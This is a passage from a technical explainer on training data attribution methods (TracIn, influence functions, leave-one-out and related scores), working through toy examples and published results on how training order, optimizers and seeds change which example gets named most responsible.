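Suppose the case q in the one-weight model has the value 9, and the learning rate is again a constant 0.5. The loss on q starts at 40.5. With A first, it falls to 8 and then to 3.125, so A scores 32.5 and B scores 4.875. With B first, it falls to 12.5 and then to 2, so B scores 28 and A scores 10.5. The exact form names whichever example came first, as the simple distance did.

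To use the exact form, one would have to choose the case before training and measure its loss at every step. Pruthi and colleagues therefore replace the change in loss by an approximation, the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients. A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, so here it is large and positive when a step on z would also lower the loss on q. In a test on handwritten digits, the approximated changes had a correlation of 0.978 with the real ones. This still requires the weights at every step, so the form people can use in practice takes them from a few checkpoints, copies of the weights that engineers save during training:

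checkpoint TracIn of z on q = the sum of ηᵢ × ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ) over the saved checkpoints i

The checkpoint form scores all examples at the same weights, whether the run used them just after the previous checkpoint or just before this one. If we save a single checkpoint after both steps of the one-weight run, the scores for the case 9 are 4.375 for A and 1.875 for B when A came first, and 3 for A and 1 for B when B came first. The checkpoint form therefore names A in both orders.

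The exact form therefore depends more on order. Pruthi and colleagues say in a footnote that the checkpoint form is in a sense an improvement, because it ignores a sequence that would be different in another run. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, give the same explanation for the greater order sensitivity they measured in the exact form. They add that when two training examples are similar, the exact form may give more credit to the one the model saw earlier, while the checkpoint form gives both about the same.

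The checkpoint form still depends on order, because order has already affected the saved weights. If the case is 6.75 instead of 9, training on A then B leaves the weight at 6.5, a little too low for the case, and A has the higher score, at 0.44. Training on B then A leaves the weight at 7, a little too high. Both examples would push it further up, so both scores are negative, and B ranks first because it would do less harm (−0.125 against −0.375).

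Ignoring the sequence also makes the checkpoint score a weaker record of what happened in the run. Pruthi and colleagues point out that one can read the score as the effect an example would have had if the run had used it at each checkpoint, and that one can compute it for examples that were never in the training set. The score is better suited to finding examples that resemble the case, as the model represents them at those checkpoints.

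The choice of checkpoints also affects which examples rank highest. Pruthi and colleagues trained an image classifier for 270 epochs on data with some false labels and compared the top-ranked mislabelled images at different checkpoints. Deer and frogs were more common among them at epoch 30, and trucks at epoch 150, probably because the network learned those classes at different times. In the digit model, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one did. The loss had flattened by the end, which left only small gradients to compare.

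### What the learning-rate schedule does

Engineers rarely keep the learning rate constant. A common schedule for language models raises it over the first tenth of the run and then lowers it to zero. An example's step-change score is roughly proportional to the learning rate at the step where the example is used, so an example in the last few batches gets a score near zero, whatever it contains. Moving that example to the peak of the schedule raises its score even if its gradient stays the same.

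The surviving share depends on all the later steps too. If αᵢ is the fraction of the way that step i moves the weight towards its example, the share of that example in the final weight is

cᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − αᵢ₊₁) × (1 − αᵢ₊₂) × … × (1 − α at the last step)

With a constant α of 0.5, the last example gets a share of ½, the one before it ¼, then ⅛, and so on. If α instead decreases as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, every example gets an equal share, which is why the run with step sizes 1 and ½ ended at the mean. *Power Lines* (2025) notes that for any set of shares, there is a schedule that produces it.

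A version of this formula applies to large models trained with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a small fraction, equal to the learning rate times a constant called the weight decay, and this product replaces α. The final weights are then a weighted average of all the updates. *Straight to Zero* (2025) stresses that an update's contribution to this average depends on the whole learning rate schedule, not just the rate at that step. The contribution measures only how much of the update is left in the weights. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) adds that an update can become less useful while it remains there, because the loss surface for its batch has since shifted.

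Research on memorisation shows a similar contrast between step change and surviving share. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) measured how strongly language models memorise training data right after using it and how much of this remains at the end of training. The immediate effect was stronger early in training and followed the learning rate. In the final model, memorisation was strongest for the last batches. The paper hypothesises that large early steps overwrite what came before, while small late steps leave more of it in place, but it did not test this by changing the learning rate schedule.

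*Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of language models with a public record of their training order, found instead that order seemed to have little effect. The training passages that a model could continue word for word were spread evenly over the run. However, only some passages can be recalled word for word, and position could still affect the model's predictions on the rest. The 2024 measurement seems more relevant to an explanation that names an example by its effect on a loss.

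### Repeated epochs

When training runs for several epochs, each example has more than one position in the order, and the named example can depend on when training stops. With A = 10 and B = 8 again, a constant learning rate of 0.5, and B before A in every epoch, B leads in total step change by 4 to 3 after one epoch and by 4.5 to 4.25 after two. After three, A leads by about 5.06 to 4.88.

In later epochs, the weight settles into a cycle in which A raises it by about 0.67 and B lowers it by the same amount. A tally of absolute changes like the one in Responsibility keeps growing for both examples, even though the weight ends each epoch where it started. If the tally kept the signs, A's total would still keep rising and B's would keep falling, and only their sum would stay the same from one epoch to the next.

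The effect of order also depends on whether the program reshuffles the data every epoch. If it does, an example sometimes follows one that helps it and sometimes one that interferes with it, so the effects of order on the final weights partly cancel. A fixed order repeats the same effects in every epoch. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small network learned to add numbers modulo 9,973 from about 0.3% of all possible pairs. The network reached 99.5% test accuracy within 659 epochs with either of two fixed orders, one of them a random shuffle, but only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs with a new shuffle every epoch.

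LeDoux chose this task so that the examples alone would not be enough for training to succeed. On an easier version, with a much smaller modulus and 26.5% of the pairs, reshuffled training also succeeded, and training with a fixed order was only about 20% faster. The result comes from a single-author preprint and provides little evidence about how much order matters in ordinary training, but it shows that repeating one order can have an effect that reshuffling removes.

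Reshuffling between epochs evens out the effect of order less in step-change scores than in the final weights. In the run above, B received 4.5 points over the first two epochs, and 4 of them came from the first step, when the weight was furthest from B's value. A new order in the second epoch could not have removed those 4 points. A language model trained for a single epoch has no later passes to even out the effect of order.

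### Sharing credit within a batch

The order of examples within a batch makes no difference, because SGD averages their gradients before updating the weight. The shuffle still determines which examples share a batch. If A = 10 and B = 8 are in the same batch, the average gradient at 0 is −9 and the weight moves to 4.5. Responsibility assigns the full 4.5 to each example.

According to Pruthi and colleagues, the exact form of TracIn offers no obvious way to divide the change in loss among the members of a batch. The gradient form, as *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, gives each member the part of the estimated change that comes from its own gradient. For a case with the value 9, A gets 22.5 and B gets 18. The loss actually falls by 30.375, well below their sum of 40.5, because the estimate uses the slope at the start of the step and the slope gets flatter along the way. The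 error would be much smaller with the small steps of real training.

When two examples conflict, their scores can depend on both the scoring method and how the shuffle batches them. Suppose A is 10 and B is −10. If they are in the same batch, their gradients cancel and the weight stays at 0. Responsibility then scores both as 0, whereas the gradient form of TracIn gives A 22.5 and B −22.5. If a different shuffle puts them in separate batches, the weight moves twice and Responsibility names whichever came last, even though both runs use each example exactly once.

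### Momentum and Adam

Up to this point, every step has depended on the current weights and the current batch alone. Most optimizers also keep a memory of earlier gradients. With momentum, the update uses a running average m:

new m = β × old m + (1 − β) × gradient on the current batch

new weights = old weights − η × new m

The constant β determines how slowly past gradients fade from the average. Let β and η both be 0.5 in the one-weight model, with m starting at 0 and the original values A = 10 and B = 8. With A first, the weight goes to 2.5 and then to 5.125. The step-change score now names B, by 2.625 to 2.5. However, 1.25 of B's 2.625 came from A's gradient, which was still in the average. If we credit each example with all the movement its own gradient caused, A contributed 3.75 and B contributed 1.375.

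With B first, the weight goes to 2 and then to 5, so the step-change score names A, by 3 to 2, although B's gradient contributed 3 of the final 5. Plain SGD gave the higher score to the first example in both orders, but with momentum the second example gets it on the same data.

With momentum at the common setting of β = 0.9, only a tenth of an example's gradient acts in the step that uses the example. The other nine tenths act in later steps, and a step-change score credits them to other examples. Responsibility compares the weights before and after each batch, so it has this problem whenever the optimizer uses momentum.

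Momentum also makes the final weights more sensitive to order. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) considers a window of K steps short enough, and a learning rate small enough, that the gradients hardly change within the window. By the end of the window, a fraction 1 − β^(K − r + 1) of the gradient from position r has taken effect. For β = 0.9 and K = 16, this fraction is 0.81 for the first gradient and 0.1 for the last. Because the fraction depends on position, the terms with a single η no longer cancel when two examples change places, so the order effect is proportional to η instead of η².

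Sweeney measured the order effect on a language model with about a billion parameters by swapping blocks of training data at several learning rates. With plain SGD, the effect grew roughly with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate would cut the effect to about a quarter. With momentum, it grew in direct proportion to the learning rate, so halving the rate would cut it only to a half. When the data is reshuffled independently, the effects of successive windows partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of windows. If the same order is repeated, the total can grow in proportion to the number of windows.

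An experiment on image classifiers supports the idea that this memory is stored in the optimizer. *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) describes training two copies of a network on the same images, distorted differently for each copy, and then training both on one identical batch. The copies' predictions moved further apart during the shared batch, and more so with higher momentum. When the optimizer's memory was reset just before that batch, the effect shrank sharply.

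Adam and its variant AdamW also keep a running average of each weight's squared gradients and divide the step by the square root of that average. Earlier examples therefore influence both the direction and the size of the current step. On the first step of a run, the averages contain only one gradient, and dividing it by the square root of its square leaves little more than its sign. Almost every weight therefore moves by about the learning rate, whichever example came first and however large its gradient was. In later steps, an example's influence can remain in the averages and affect the loss only some time afterwards. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) tracks this delayed effect by disturbing a single batch and following the response.

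Pruthi and colleagues acknowledged that the gradient formula should change for optimizers such as Adam, and Hammoudeh and Lowd list TracIn's assumption of SGD without momentum as one of its weaknesses. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that scores that assume SGD match the real effect of removing an example much less well when the model was trained with AdamW. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes two methods that correct for Adam's scaling. LESS adapts TracIn to this scaling and chose better training data for models that use Adam. TrackStar divides each gradient by Adam's running scale, and its developers reported that uncorrected scores tended to pick out long examples with large gradients instead of influential ones.

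These corrections identify more accurately which gradient caused which movement, but the answer still depends on the order of the data. In the momentum example, following the gradients names A if A came first and B if B came first.

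## What happens to the scores when training is repeated in another order

How much a new order changes the scores depends heavily on the scoring method. K and Søgaard trained a small image classifier four times from the same starting weights, with the data in a different order each time, and compared each training image's scores. They then kept the order fixed and changed the starting weights. The three-seed experiment on Responsibility had not separated the effects of order and starting weights.

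### The same thousand digits in four orders

The training set was 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, half zeros and half ones, and the classifier got at least 95% of the test images right. For each of 200 test images, K and Søgaard scored all the training images in every run and compared the runs in pairs. One of their measures was overlap, the share of the 100 highest-scoring images in one run that were also in the top 100 of the other. Unrelated scores would give an overlap of about 10%. Another measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two runs rank all the images in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

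They tested three simpler scores besides leave-one-out, the influence function and the two forms of TracIn. The gradient dot product is like checkpoint TracIn with the final weights as the only checkpoint. The gradient cosine is the same dot product after both gradients are scaled to length one. Representer point selection compares how the network's last hidden layer responds to the training image and to the test image, and gives more weight to training images that the model still fits badly.

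| Score | Overlap, new order (%) | Overlap, new starting weights (%) | Rank correlation, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 16.6 | 18.8 | 0.046 |
| Influence function | 32.8 | 26.1 | 0.066 |
| Exact TracIn | 19.0 | 55.3 | 0.432 |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 78.6 | 55.8 | 0.954 |
| Representer points | 84.1 | 62.5 | 0.982 |
| Gradient dot product | 81.6 | 59.1 | 0.774 |
| Gradient cosine | 71.2 | 55.4 | 0.956 |

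Exact TracIn kept only 19 of its top 100 images when the training order changed, but 55 when the starting weights changed. For every score that uses only saved weights, new starting weights changed the rankings more than a new order did. This fits the arithmetic of the one-weight model. On a second dataset of about 800 handwritten letters (A and B), overlap between orders was again low for exact TracIn, at 22%, compared with 70% for the checkpoint form.

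K and Søgaard did not test Responsibility. It is also a step-change score, so it is probably about as sensitive to training order as exact TracIn, but nobody seems to have measured this.

The low figure for leave-one-out has a different cause. Removing one of 500 zeros barely changes the loss of a classifier that already separates zeros from ones almost perfectly, and the tiny difference is mostly noise from retraining.

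The influence function's scores had almost no correlation between training orders, yet a third of the top images stayed the same, possibly because some images get large scores in every run but the sign varies. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 images have large scores, and each is positive in a random half of the runs. Any two runs would then share about 50% of their top 100 images, although the correlation between their scores would be zero.

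### A stable ranking with an unstable first place

None of these figures measures how often the same image ranked first. Checkpoint TracIn kept about 79 of its top 100 images, but the top-ranked image could have changed every time or never.

Two training runs can produce almost perfectly correlated scores and still rank different examples first. Suppose that, over many runs in different orders, example A scores 100 on average, example B scores 99, and no other example scores close to either. Across the whole dataset, the average scores have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 20. Changing the order adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every score in every run. The scores from two runs will then have a correlation of about 0.99. But B will outscore A in about 36% of runs, and two runs will have the same top example only about 54% of the time,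 compared with 50% if each run picked A or B by a coin toss.

Whether the explanation names the same example after reordering depends on how large the gap between the top two scores is compared with the noise. Correlation across 1,000 examples gives almost no information about that gap. A user who sees only the name can't tell whether the example led by one point or by fifty.

K and Søgaard report a real case of the same kind. On images of letters, gradient cosine scores had a correlation of 0.988 between pairs of runs that differed in both starting weights and training order, but the top-scoring tenth of training images overlapped by only 35%. The scores probably form two clusters, high for training images with the same letter as the test image and low for the others. The gap between the clusters would produce the high correlation, while tiny differences within the upper cluster would determine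 which images rank highest.

### Averaging over many runs

K and Søgaard propose expected influence as a remedy. They observe that a change in loss at a training step depends on both the example and the model's current state, so exact TracIn is wrong to attribute it to the example alone. To assess the example itself, they argue, one should average over the states a model is likely to pass through in training. In practice, this means averaging the scores from many models trained with different starting weights and different orders of the training examples.

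To test whether the average stabilizes, they trained two separate sets of 20 models, averaged the scores within each set and compared the two averages. As a baseline, they compared 50 pairs of single models.

| Score | Digits, single runs (%) | Digits, averages of 20 (%) | Letters, single runs (%) | Letters, averages of 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17.5 | 25.8 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Influence function | 28.9 | 28.9 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
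| Exact TracIn | 21.9 | 18.6 | 23.2 | 38.4 |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 62.4 | 81.7 | 61.2 | 83.0 |
| Representer points | 67.5 | 93.5 | 62.2 | 82.5 |
| Gradient dot product | 57.8 | 87.3 | 64.5 | 77.9 |
| Gradient cosine | 62.2 | 89.4 | 35.2 | 62.1 |

The table gives the overlap of the top tenth. Averaging clearly helped the four scores at the bottom and did little for the influence function. With exact TracIn on the digits, averaging made the scores more consistent across the training set as a whole, raising the correlation from 0.411 to 0.667, but it did not make the choice of top images more consistent. Their overlap fell from 21.9% to 18.6%, which may be chance, since there was only one pair of averages to compare.

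Averages of 20 runs should also have agreed with each other more than they did. If the noise were independent and about equally large in every run, a standard statistical formula predicts that a correlation of 0.411 between single runs would rise to about 0.93 between averages of 20. The shortfall suggests that a few runs with very large scores dominated the averages, or that scores from different runs were almost unrelated for some test images. If a few runs dominated, averaging ranks instead of raw scores might help.

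Two engineers who each trained 20 digit models and averaged exact TracIn scores would share only about 19 of their top 100 images. With checkpoint TracIn they would share about 82, but they could still disagree about which image ranks first. In the invented case above, with a gap of 1 and noise of 2, it takes about 22 runs to put A ahead of B with 95% probability. If the gap were 0.1, it would take about 2,200. If ten photographs of the same dog have equal expected scores, the top-ranked photograph can keep changing no matter how many runs are averaged.

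### Redundant and planted examples

Averaging doesn't help with redundancy. K and Søgaard draw a small dataset of two classes that includes a pair of green triangles and a pair of red ones. As with the ten dog photographs, removing one green triangle changes almost nothing, because the other keeps the boundary between the classes in place. Leave-one-out therefore gives each green triangle a score near zero, even though removing both moves the boundary completely, and averaging many such scores still gives a result near zero. This can happen even with a convex loss, where the order makes no difference.

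This and the instability are why K and Søgaard reject leave-one-out as the standard for judging other scores. They also reject some common sanity checks, including one that requires a training example to rank first when the case to explain is an exact copy of it. An example closer to the boundary could matter more, because removing it could change the prediction while removing the identical example might not.

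They propose a test with planted data instead. They added a trigger pattern to 100 of the training zeros and relabelled them as ones, so that the model would learn to classify any zero with the pattern as a one. They then added the same pattern to 100 test zeros and checked whether the planted images had higher average scores than the clean ones. With scores averaged over 20 models, every method passed on the digits. In a similar test on the letters, only the two forms of TracIn and the gradient cosine passed.

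Stability and success did not go together in this test. Representer points had the most stable ranking on the digits but failed on the letters, while exact TracIn succeeded on both even though its top tenth was unstable. This may be because the test compares group averages. Training order can determine which of the 100 planted images gets most of the credit without changing how much the group gets. Exact TracIn would then be right to point to the planted images, but which one it ranked first would depend mostly on the training order.

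### Comparing signal with noise

An average hides how much the scores vary between runs. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat every score as a random variable, a quantity that can take different values with different probabilities. They treat the trained models from many runs as samples from a posterior, which in Bayesian statistics is the probability distribution of an unknown quantity given the data. Here the unknown quantity is the network's weights. The full dataset has one posterior and the dataset without example z has another, and a leave-one-out score compares a model drawn from each.

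The noise dominates when the standard deviation of this score is larger than its average absolute size. To compare the two, Nguyen and colleagues used a t-test, which divides the average score by a measure of its uncertainty and gives a p-value. A p-value near zero means noise alone would be unlikely to produce such an average. They reported the mean p-value over all pairs of training and test images.

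This takes a lot of training, so the datasets were tiny: 150 training images of three kinds of digits, and 500 training photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained ten models on each full dataset and ten more with each example removed, and usually used the last five checkpoints of each model. They removed an example by giving its loss a weight of zero, which keeps every other example in its place in the training order.

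With a two-layer network on the digits, the mean p-value for leave-one-out was 0.331 when the starting weights varied and 0.025 when only the order varied. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that, for given starting weights, almost every training digit had a consistent effect on almost every test digit. On the photographs, noise dominated in both cases (0.692 and 0.487). Nguyen and colleagues identify starting weights as the larger source of variation, which agrees with K and Søgaard's results for scores based on saved weights. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test exact TracIn, the only score for which K and Søgaard found that order clearly caused more variation than starting weights.

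Leave-one-out looks much more reliable here than in the earlier digit experiment, where scores agreed little when training was repeated in a new order. This is probably in part because the training set here has 150 images rather than 1,000, so each image matters more. Nguyen and colleagues also tested scores averaged over ten runs, whereas the earlier experiment compared single runs.

Scores were noisier for larger models. With only the order varied, the mean p-value for leave-one-out on the digits was 0.025 for the two-layer network, 0.370 for a three-layer network, and 0.786 for a vision transformer. The transformer had the highest value even though most of its weights were fixed and it had about as many trainable weights as the three-layer network. With more training data, the noise first rose and then fell, but it fell only because all the scores became very small.

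These p-values are more useful for comparing noise levels than as probabilities of error. For examples with no effect, a correct test gives p-values that average about 0.5, and several of the reported means are well above that.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting a score only when the effect is large compared with the noise. Few pairs of training and test examples met this condition, but most of the experiments had some. Finding them requires repeated training, and where there are none, Nguyen and colleagues advise against using these explanations at all. They also warn against methods that are more stable than the effect they estimate. Such a method can give the same answer in every run because it ignores whatever makes the true effect vary. With varied starting weights, the gradient cosine had a mean p-value of 0.003 on the digits, against 0.331 for leave-one-out.

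The scores that take less computation also could not replace retraining. In the digit experiment with varied starting weights, none of their averages correlated with the average leave-one-out effect. Their standard deviations did correlate with those of the leave-one-out effect, but their p-values correlated poorly, so these scores cannot reliably identify trustworthy pairs.

The test compares an example's score with zero, not with the runner-up's score, so an example can pass without being the most responsible one. In the invented case above, A and B would both pass easily, with scores around 100 and noise of 2, but they would still swap ranks in about a third of runs. To justify naming one example as the most responsible, one would have to test the difference between the two highest scores.

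### Predicting the whole distribution

Removing an example can change how much the runs disagree even if the average stays the same. Suppose that, with a certain photograph in the dataset, every run gives our cat a 50% probability of being a dog. Without the photograph, half of the runs give 10% and the other half give 90%. The average is still 50%, so the photograph's expected influence is zero, even though including it kept the runs from splitting.

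Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, make the whole distribution the target. Their aim is to predict how the spread of results over all possible runs would change if an example left the dataset. They define distributional influence as

influence of z = the difference between the distribution of results with z and the distribution without z

One can compare the means of the two distributions, which gives the same result as averaging the scores, or compare their variances. Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the results of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. In the cat example, every result moves by 40 percentage points, so the Wasserstein distance is 40 points, while the difference in means is zero.

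The choice of measure can change which example is named most responsible. In a small regression problem, where a network fits a curve through points, removing point 30 changed the average prediction the most. Removing point 31 changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, and it had the largest Wasserstein influence. Someone who could train unlimited models would therefore still have to decide what "most responsible" means. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found similar differences with an image generator trained on paintings, where the Wasserstein distance, the mean and a single run each gave a different list of top images.

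Mlodozeniec and colleagues object to fixing the random seed and asking what that one run would have done without the example, because training is chaotic and a tiny change can move the weights to a completely different region. The order doesn't stay fixed either. With batches of 100, deleting an image from the first batch moves the first image of the second batch into the first, and every later batch changes too. Nguyen and colleagues instead gave the image a weight of zero, which keeps the batches from shifting, but training is still chaotic.

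One test used influence functions to choose 5,000 images to remove from CIFAR-10 before retraining an image classifier. Choosing images by their average score over ten seeds improved accuracy more than choosing separately for each seed. This supports averaging when the aim is a better dataset, though a good choice of 5,000 images doesn't depend on which of them ranks first.

### What influence functions describe

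The more surprising claim in this work is that the ordinary influence function already describes a distribution. On this reading, if one trains many models on the full dataset and uses the influence function to shift the weights of each, the shifted models approximate the distribution of models one would get by training many times without the example. An individual shifted model need not match the one that the same seed would have produced without the example.

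The argument follows the effect of an example through training. Let r be the change in the weights for a small reduction in the importance of the example. In a model with a single weight, if h is the curvature of the average loss and g is the gradient of the example's loss, then r changes on average at each step according to

new r = (1 − ηh) × old r + ηg

The first part shrinks the effect built up so far, and the second adds a new contribution. Near a minimum, h and g hardly change, and r approaches g/h from any starting point. This limit is the influence function, the gradient multiplied by the inverse of the curvature. The history of the run no longer affects r, except that it determined which minimum the run reached. With many weights, it can also have a lasting effect in directions where the loss is flat.

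This argument doesn't need a loss with a single minimum, which makes it much more general than the classical one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do make other assumptions:

- The average loss and the example's loss change smoothly, and the weights stay within bounds.
- The learning rate shrinks, but slowly enough that the steps could add up to any distance.
- At a minimum, the example's gradient has no component in directions where the average loss is flat.
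- Curvature at a minimum is either zero or at least some fixed positive amount.
- Once close to a minimum, training approaches it quickly enough that the remaining path has a limited length.

In a test of the prediction on a regression task about the strength of concrete, the influence function's predictions late in training had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from following the whole run, and the flat directions contributed very little. In a second argument, the final weights follow a probability distribution concentrated at the lowest points of the loss. The influence function then gives the best small shift from the old distribution to the new one if the example's loss is the same at all of those points.

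The first argument doesn't fit well for a language model trained for one epoch with a learning rate that falls to zero on schedule, because the run may end long before r settles. Even where the argument holds, it doesn't justify trusting the top example from a single run. Each run can end in a different minimum with its own g and h, so its top example is one draw from a distribution of possible top examples.

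Mlodozeniec and colleagues also dispute that leave-one-out is a broken standard. They call it noisy, because removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution so little that detecting the shift takes many runs. In their test, predicted and actual results were almost uncorrelated for single models but clearly correlated after averaging over seeds. Nguyen and colleagues had found no such correlation between averages, but they used other estimators, and with only ten runs per condition their averages may also have been too noisy. If Mlodozeniec and colleagues are right, leave-one-out can still serve as a standard, but only with a very large number of runs.

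### Learning from past runs what an order will do

All of these approaches remove order from the answer or treat it as noise. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a program that takes a planned sequence of training examples and predicts the loss on a chosen case after every step. The program learns from records of earlier runs, without access to the model's weights or gradients.

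The simplest version gives each training example two numbers, a multiplier α and an addition β. With batches of one,

loss after the step = α × loss before the step + β

Suppose example P halves the loss (α = 0.5, β = 0) and example Q subtracts 0.2 (α = 1, β = −0.2). Starting from a loss of 1, training on P and then Q gives 0.5 and then 0.3. Training on Q and then P gives 0.8 and then 0.4. The final loss depends on the order, although each example has the same α and β in both runs.

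The credit also depends on the order. If the loss starts at 1, Q gets 0.2 in either order, while P gets 0.5 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so P ranks first either way. If the loss starts at 0.5, Q still gets 0.2, but P gets 0.25 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second. Q therefore becomes the most responsible example when P comes second, only because P has less loss left to halve.

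Giving each example a multiplier separates what the example tends to do from the credit it received in a particular run. Guu and colleagues use the multiplier to describe redundancy, since two examples that each halve the loss have the same multiplier but get different credit. They show that TracIn and the influence function both correspond to versions that use only additive effects. In these versions, an example has the same effect wherever it comes in the order, so the predicted final loss can't depend on order.

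They tested the method by fine-tuning language models, which means training an existing model further on a small dataset. In most experiments, each run trained on 64 examples from a pool of 100 for four epochs, with a new shuffle each time. Of the 32 runs per setup, they used 20 to fit the numbers, two to adjust a setting and ten for the test. One measure was the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses across the test cases.

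On a task about plausible causes and effects, with a three-billion-parameter model and only a small set of trainable weights, this correlation was 0.886 for the full method, 0.786 for the version with additions and 0.469 for checkpoint TracIn. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 0.887, 0.543 and 0.034, in the same order. When all the weights were trainable, the full method's correlations were lower, between 0.38 and 0.81.

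The multipliers clearly help, which is some evidence that examples interact in the way the method assumes. But the test runs used different examples as well as different orders, so the figures don't show how well the method predicts the effect of order alone. The correlation also ranks test cases by final loss and doesn't check whether the method correctly identifies the training example that contributed most.

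The method must also learn two numbers for every training example, separately for each case it explains, and the training records must include each example at least twice. Guu and colleagues point out that it can't represent two examples that only work together. For instance, a model might need both "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe" to learn that Paris is in Europe. The formula leaves out the learning rate and the optimizer's memory. Few developers could repeat the full training of a large language model to collect the records, because a single run may take months.

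### Tests on larger models

For larger models, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and most of it does not isolate the effect of order. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared models of different sizes using TRAK, which approximates a trained network by a simpler linear model and computes influence scores for that. The paper used these scores to predict the losses of large classifiers trained on random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Scores from the large model had a correlation of 0.21 with the actual losses, and scores from models 1,000 times smaller reached 0.19. The highest-scoring training images also looked much the same across sizes. If scores from another network do almost as well, much of what they capture can't be specific to one training run. But 0.21 is a low correlation, which the paper attributes partly to the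 randomness of retraining.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) offers the most encouraging result for language models. It traces parts of a model, such as the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, back to training texts, and reports that the ranking of the most influential texts stayed highly consistent across random seeds. However, none of its four robustness checks tests presentation order separately. A score for a general mechanism that many texts support may also be more stable than a score for one particular decision.

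*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models that learn from artificial tables how to make predictions about new ones. Across different seeds and checkpoints, the stability of the rankings was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Adding up the scores of all training tasks from the same generating process raised these figures to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. According to the paper, small changes can reorder training tasks that could substitute for each other, as with the ten dog photographs. Naming a group of similar examples therefore seems somewhat safer than naming one, though the improvement was modest. The paper also notes that two methods can each be stable and still disagree about which tasks matter.

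The least stable results come from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and then trains on them according to the rewards they receive. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) trained a model with three seeds and identical settings, and tested whether gradient scores could pick out the relevant answers better than chance. After the study corrected for how fluent the answers were, the score based on the gradient's length beat chance with the first seed, the score based on its direction did so with the second, and both did with the third. With the second seed, the direction score reached 0.624, where 0.5 is chance, but it fell to 0.526 on a fresh set of answers from the same saved model. In reinforcement learning, a model's early updates affect which answers it produces later, so two runs train on different answers, and the example that ranks first in one may not exist in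 the other.

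## Measuring an example's effect at its place in one run

Averages over many runs describe the data, but someone who has already deployed a model may want to know how an example affected that model. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out, the skipping rule from the one-weight model, measures this effect for one use of one example.

Hara and colleagues introduced it in 2019 under the name SGD-influence and used it to clean training data. Suppose a run of T steps uses example z at step s. One repeats the run up to that step, leaves z out of the batch, and then continues with the same batches and learning rates as before. If θ_T stands for the original final weights and θ′_T for the altered ones, the effect on a case q is

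trajectory-specific leave-one-out of z at step s on q = L(q, θ′_T) − L(q, θ_T)

A positive value means that this use of z lowered the final loss on q. If the run lasts three epochs, z has three such values, one for each use, and they can differ. The definition sums the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them, so leaving z out does not give the other examples more weight.

### Following one use to the end of the run

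Exact values require a partial rerun for every use of every example, or half a million reruns for 50,000 photographs and ten epochs. The usual estimate needs only the original run and is based on how a very small change at step s spreads through the later steps.

Let ε be the fraction of z's gradient that we take out of step s, so that ε = 0 leaves the run alone and ε = 1 removes z from the step. Let d be the resulting shift in the weights per unit of ε. The original step subtracted η_s∇L(z, θ_s) from the weights on account of z, so just after the step

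d = η_s × ∇L(z, θ_s)

The later steps use the same batches, but they start from shifted weights and therefore have slightly different gradients. A shift of d changes the gradient at step k by about H_k d, where H_k is the Hessian of that batch's loss. SGD subtracts η_k times the gradient, so

new d = old d − η_k H_k × old d = (I − η_k H_k) × old d

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers as it is. Repeating this for every later step gives the shift in the final weights. A dot product with the gradient of the loss on q then turns the shift into a change in loss:

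effect of z on q ≈ η_s × ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ × (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) × … × (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) × ∇L(z, θ_s)

We can check this on the one-weight model with A = 10, then B = 8, and a learning rate of 0.5. The curvature is 1, so each later step multiplies the shift by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A's gradient at the starting weight of 0 is −10, which gives a shift of −5 after the step on A and −2.5 after the step on B. B's gradient at 5 is −3, which gives a shift of −1.5, and no later step reduces it. The sizes of these shifts match the 2.5 and 1.5 we found by skipping the steps.

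The formula gives the exact weights here because the loss is quadratic, but it only approximates the change in loss. For a case with the value 9, the gradient at the final weight of 6.5 is −2.5, so the estimates are 6.25 for A and 3.75 for B. The true changes are 9.375 and 4.875. The estimates are too low because they assume the slope at 6.5 stays constant, while the real loss gets steeper as the weight moves away from 9. A ranks first either way, but if the two examples' effects had been closer, the estimates could have ranked them in the wrong order.

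With many weights, the product changes the shift by different amounts in different directions. In directions where the later batches' loss curves upwards, each small step shrinks the shift. Where their loss is flat, the shift survives to the end of the run. Where it curves downwards, the shift grows, and after many steps a straight-line estimate may no longer be accurate.

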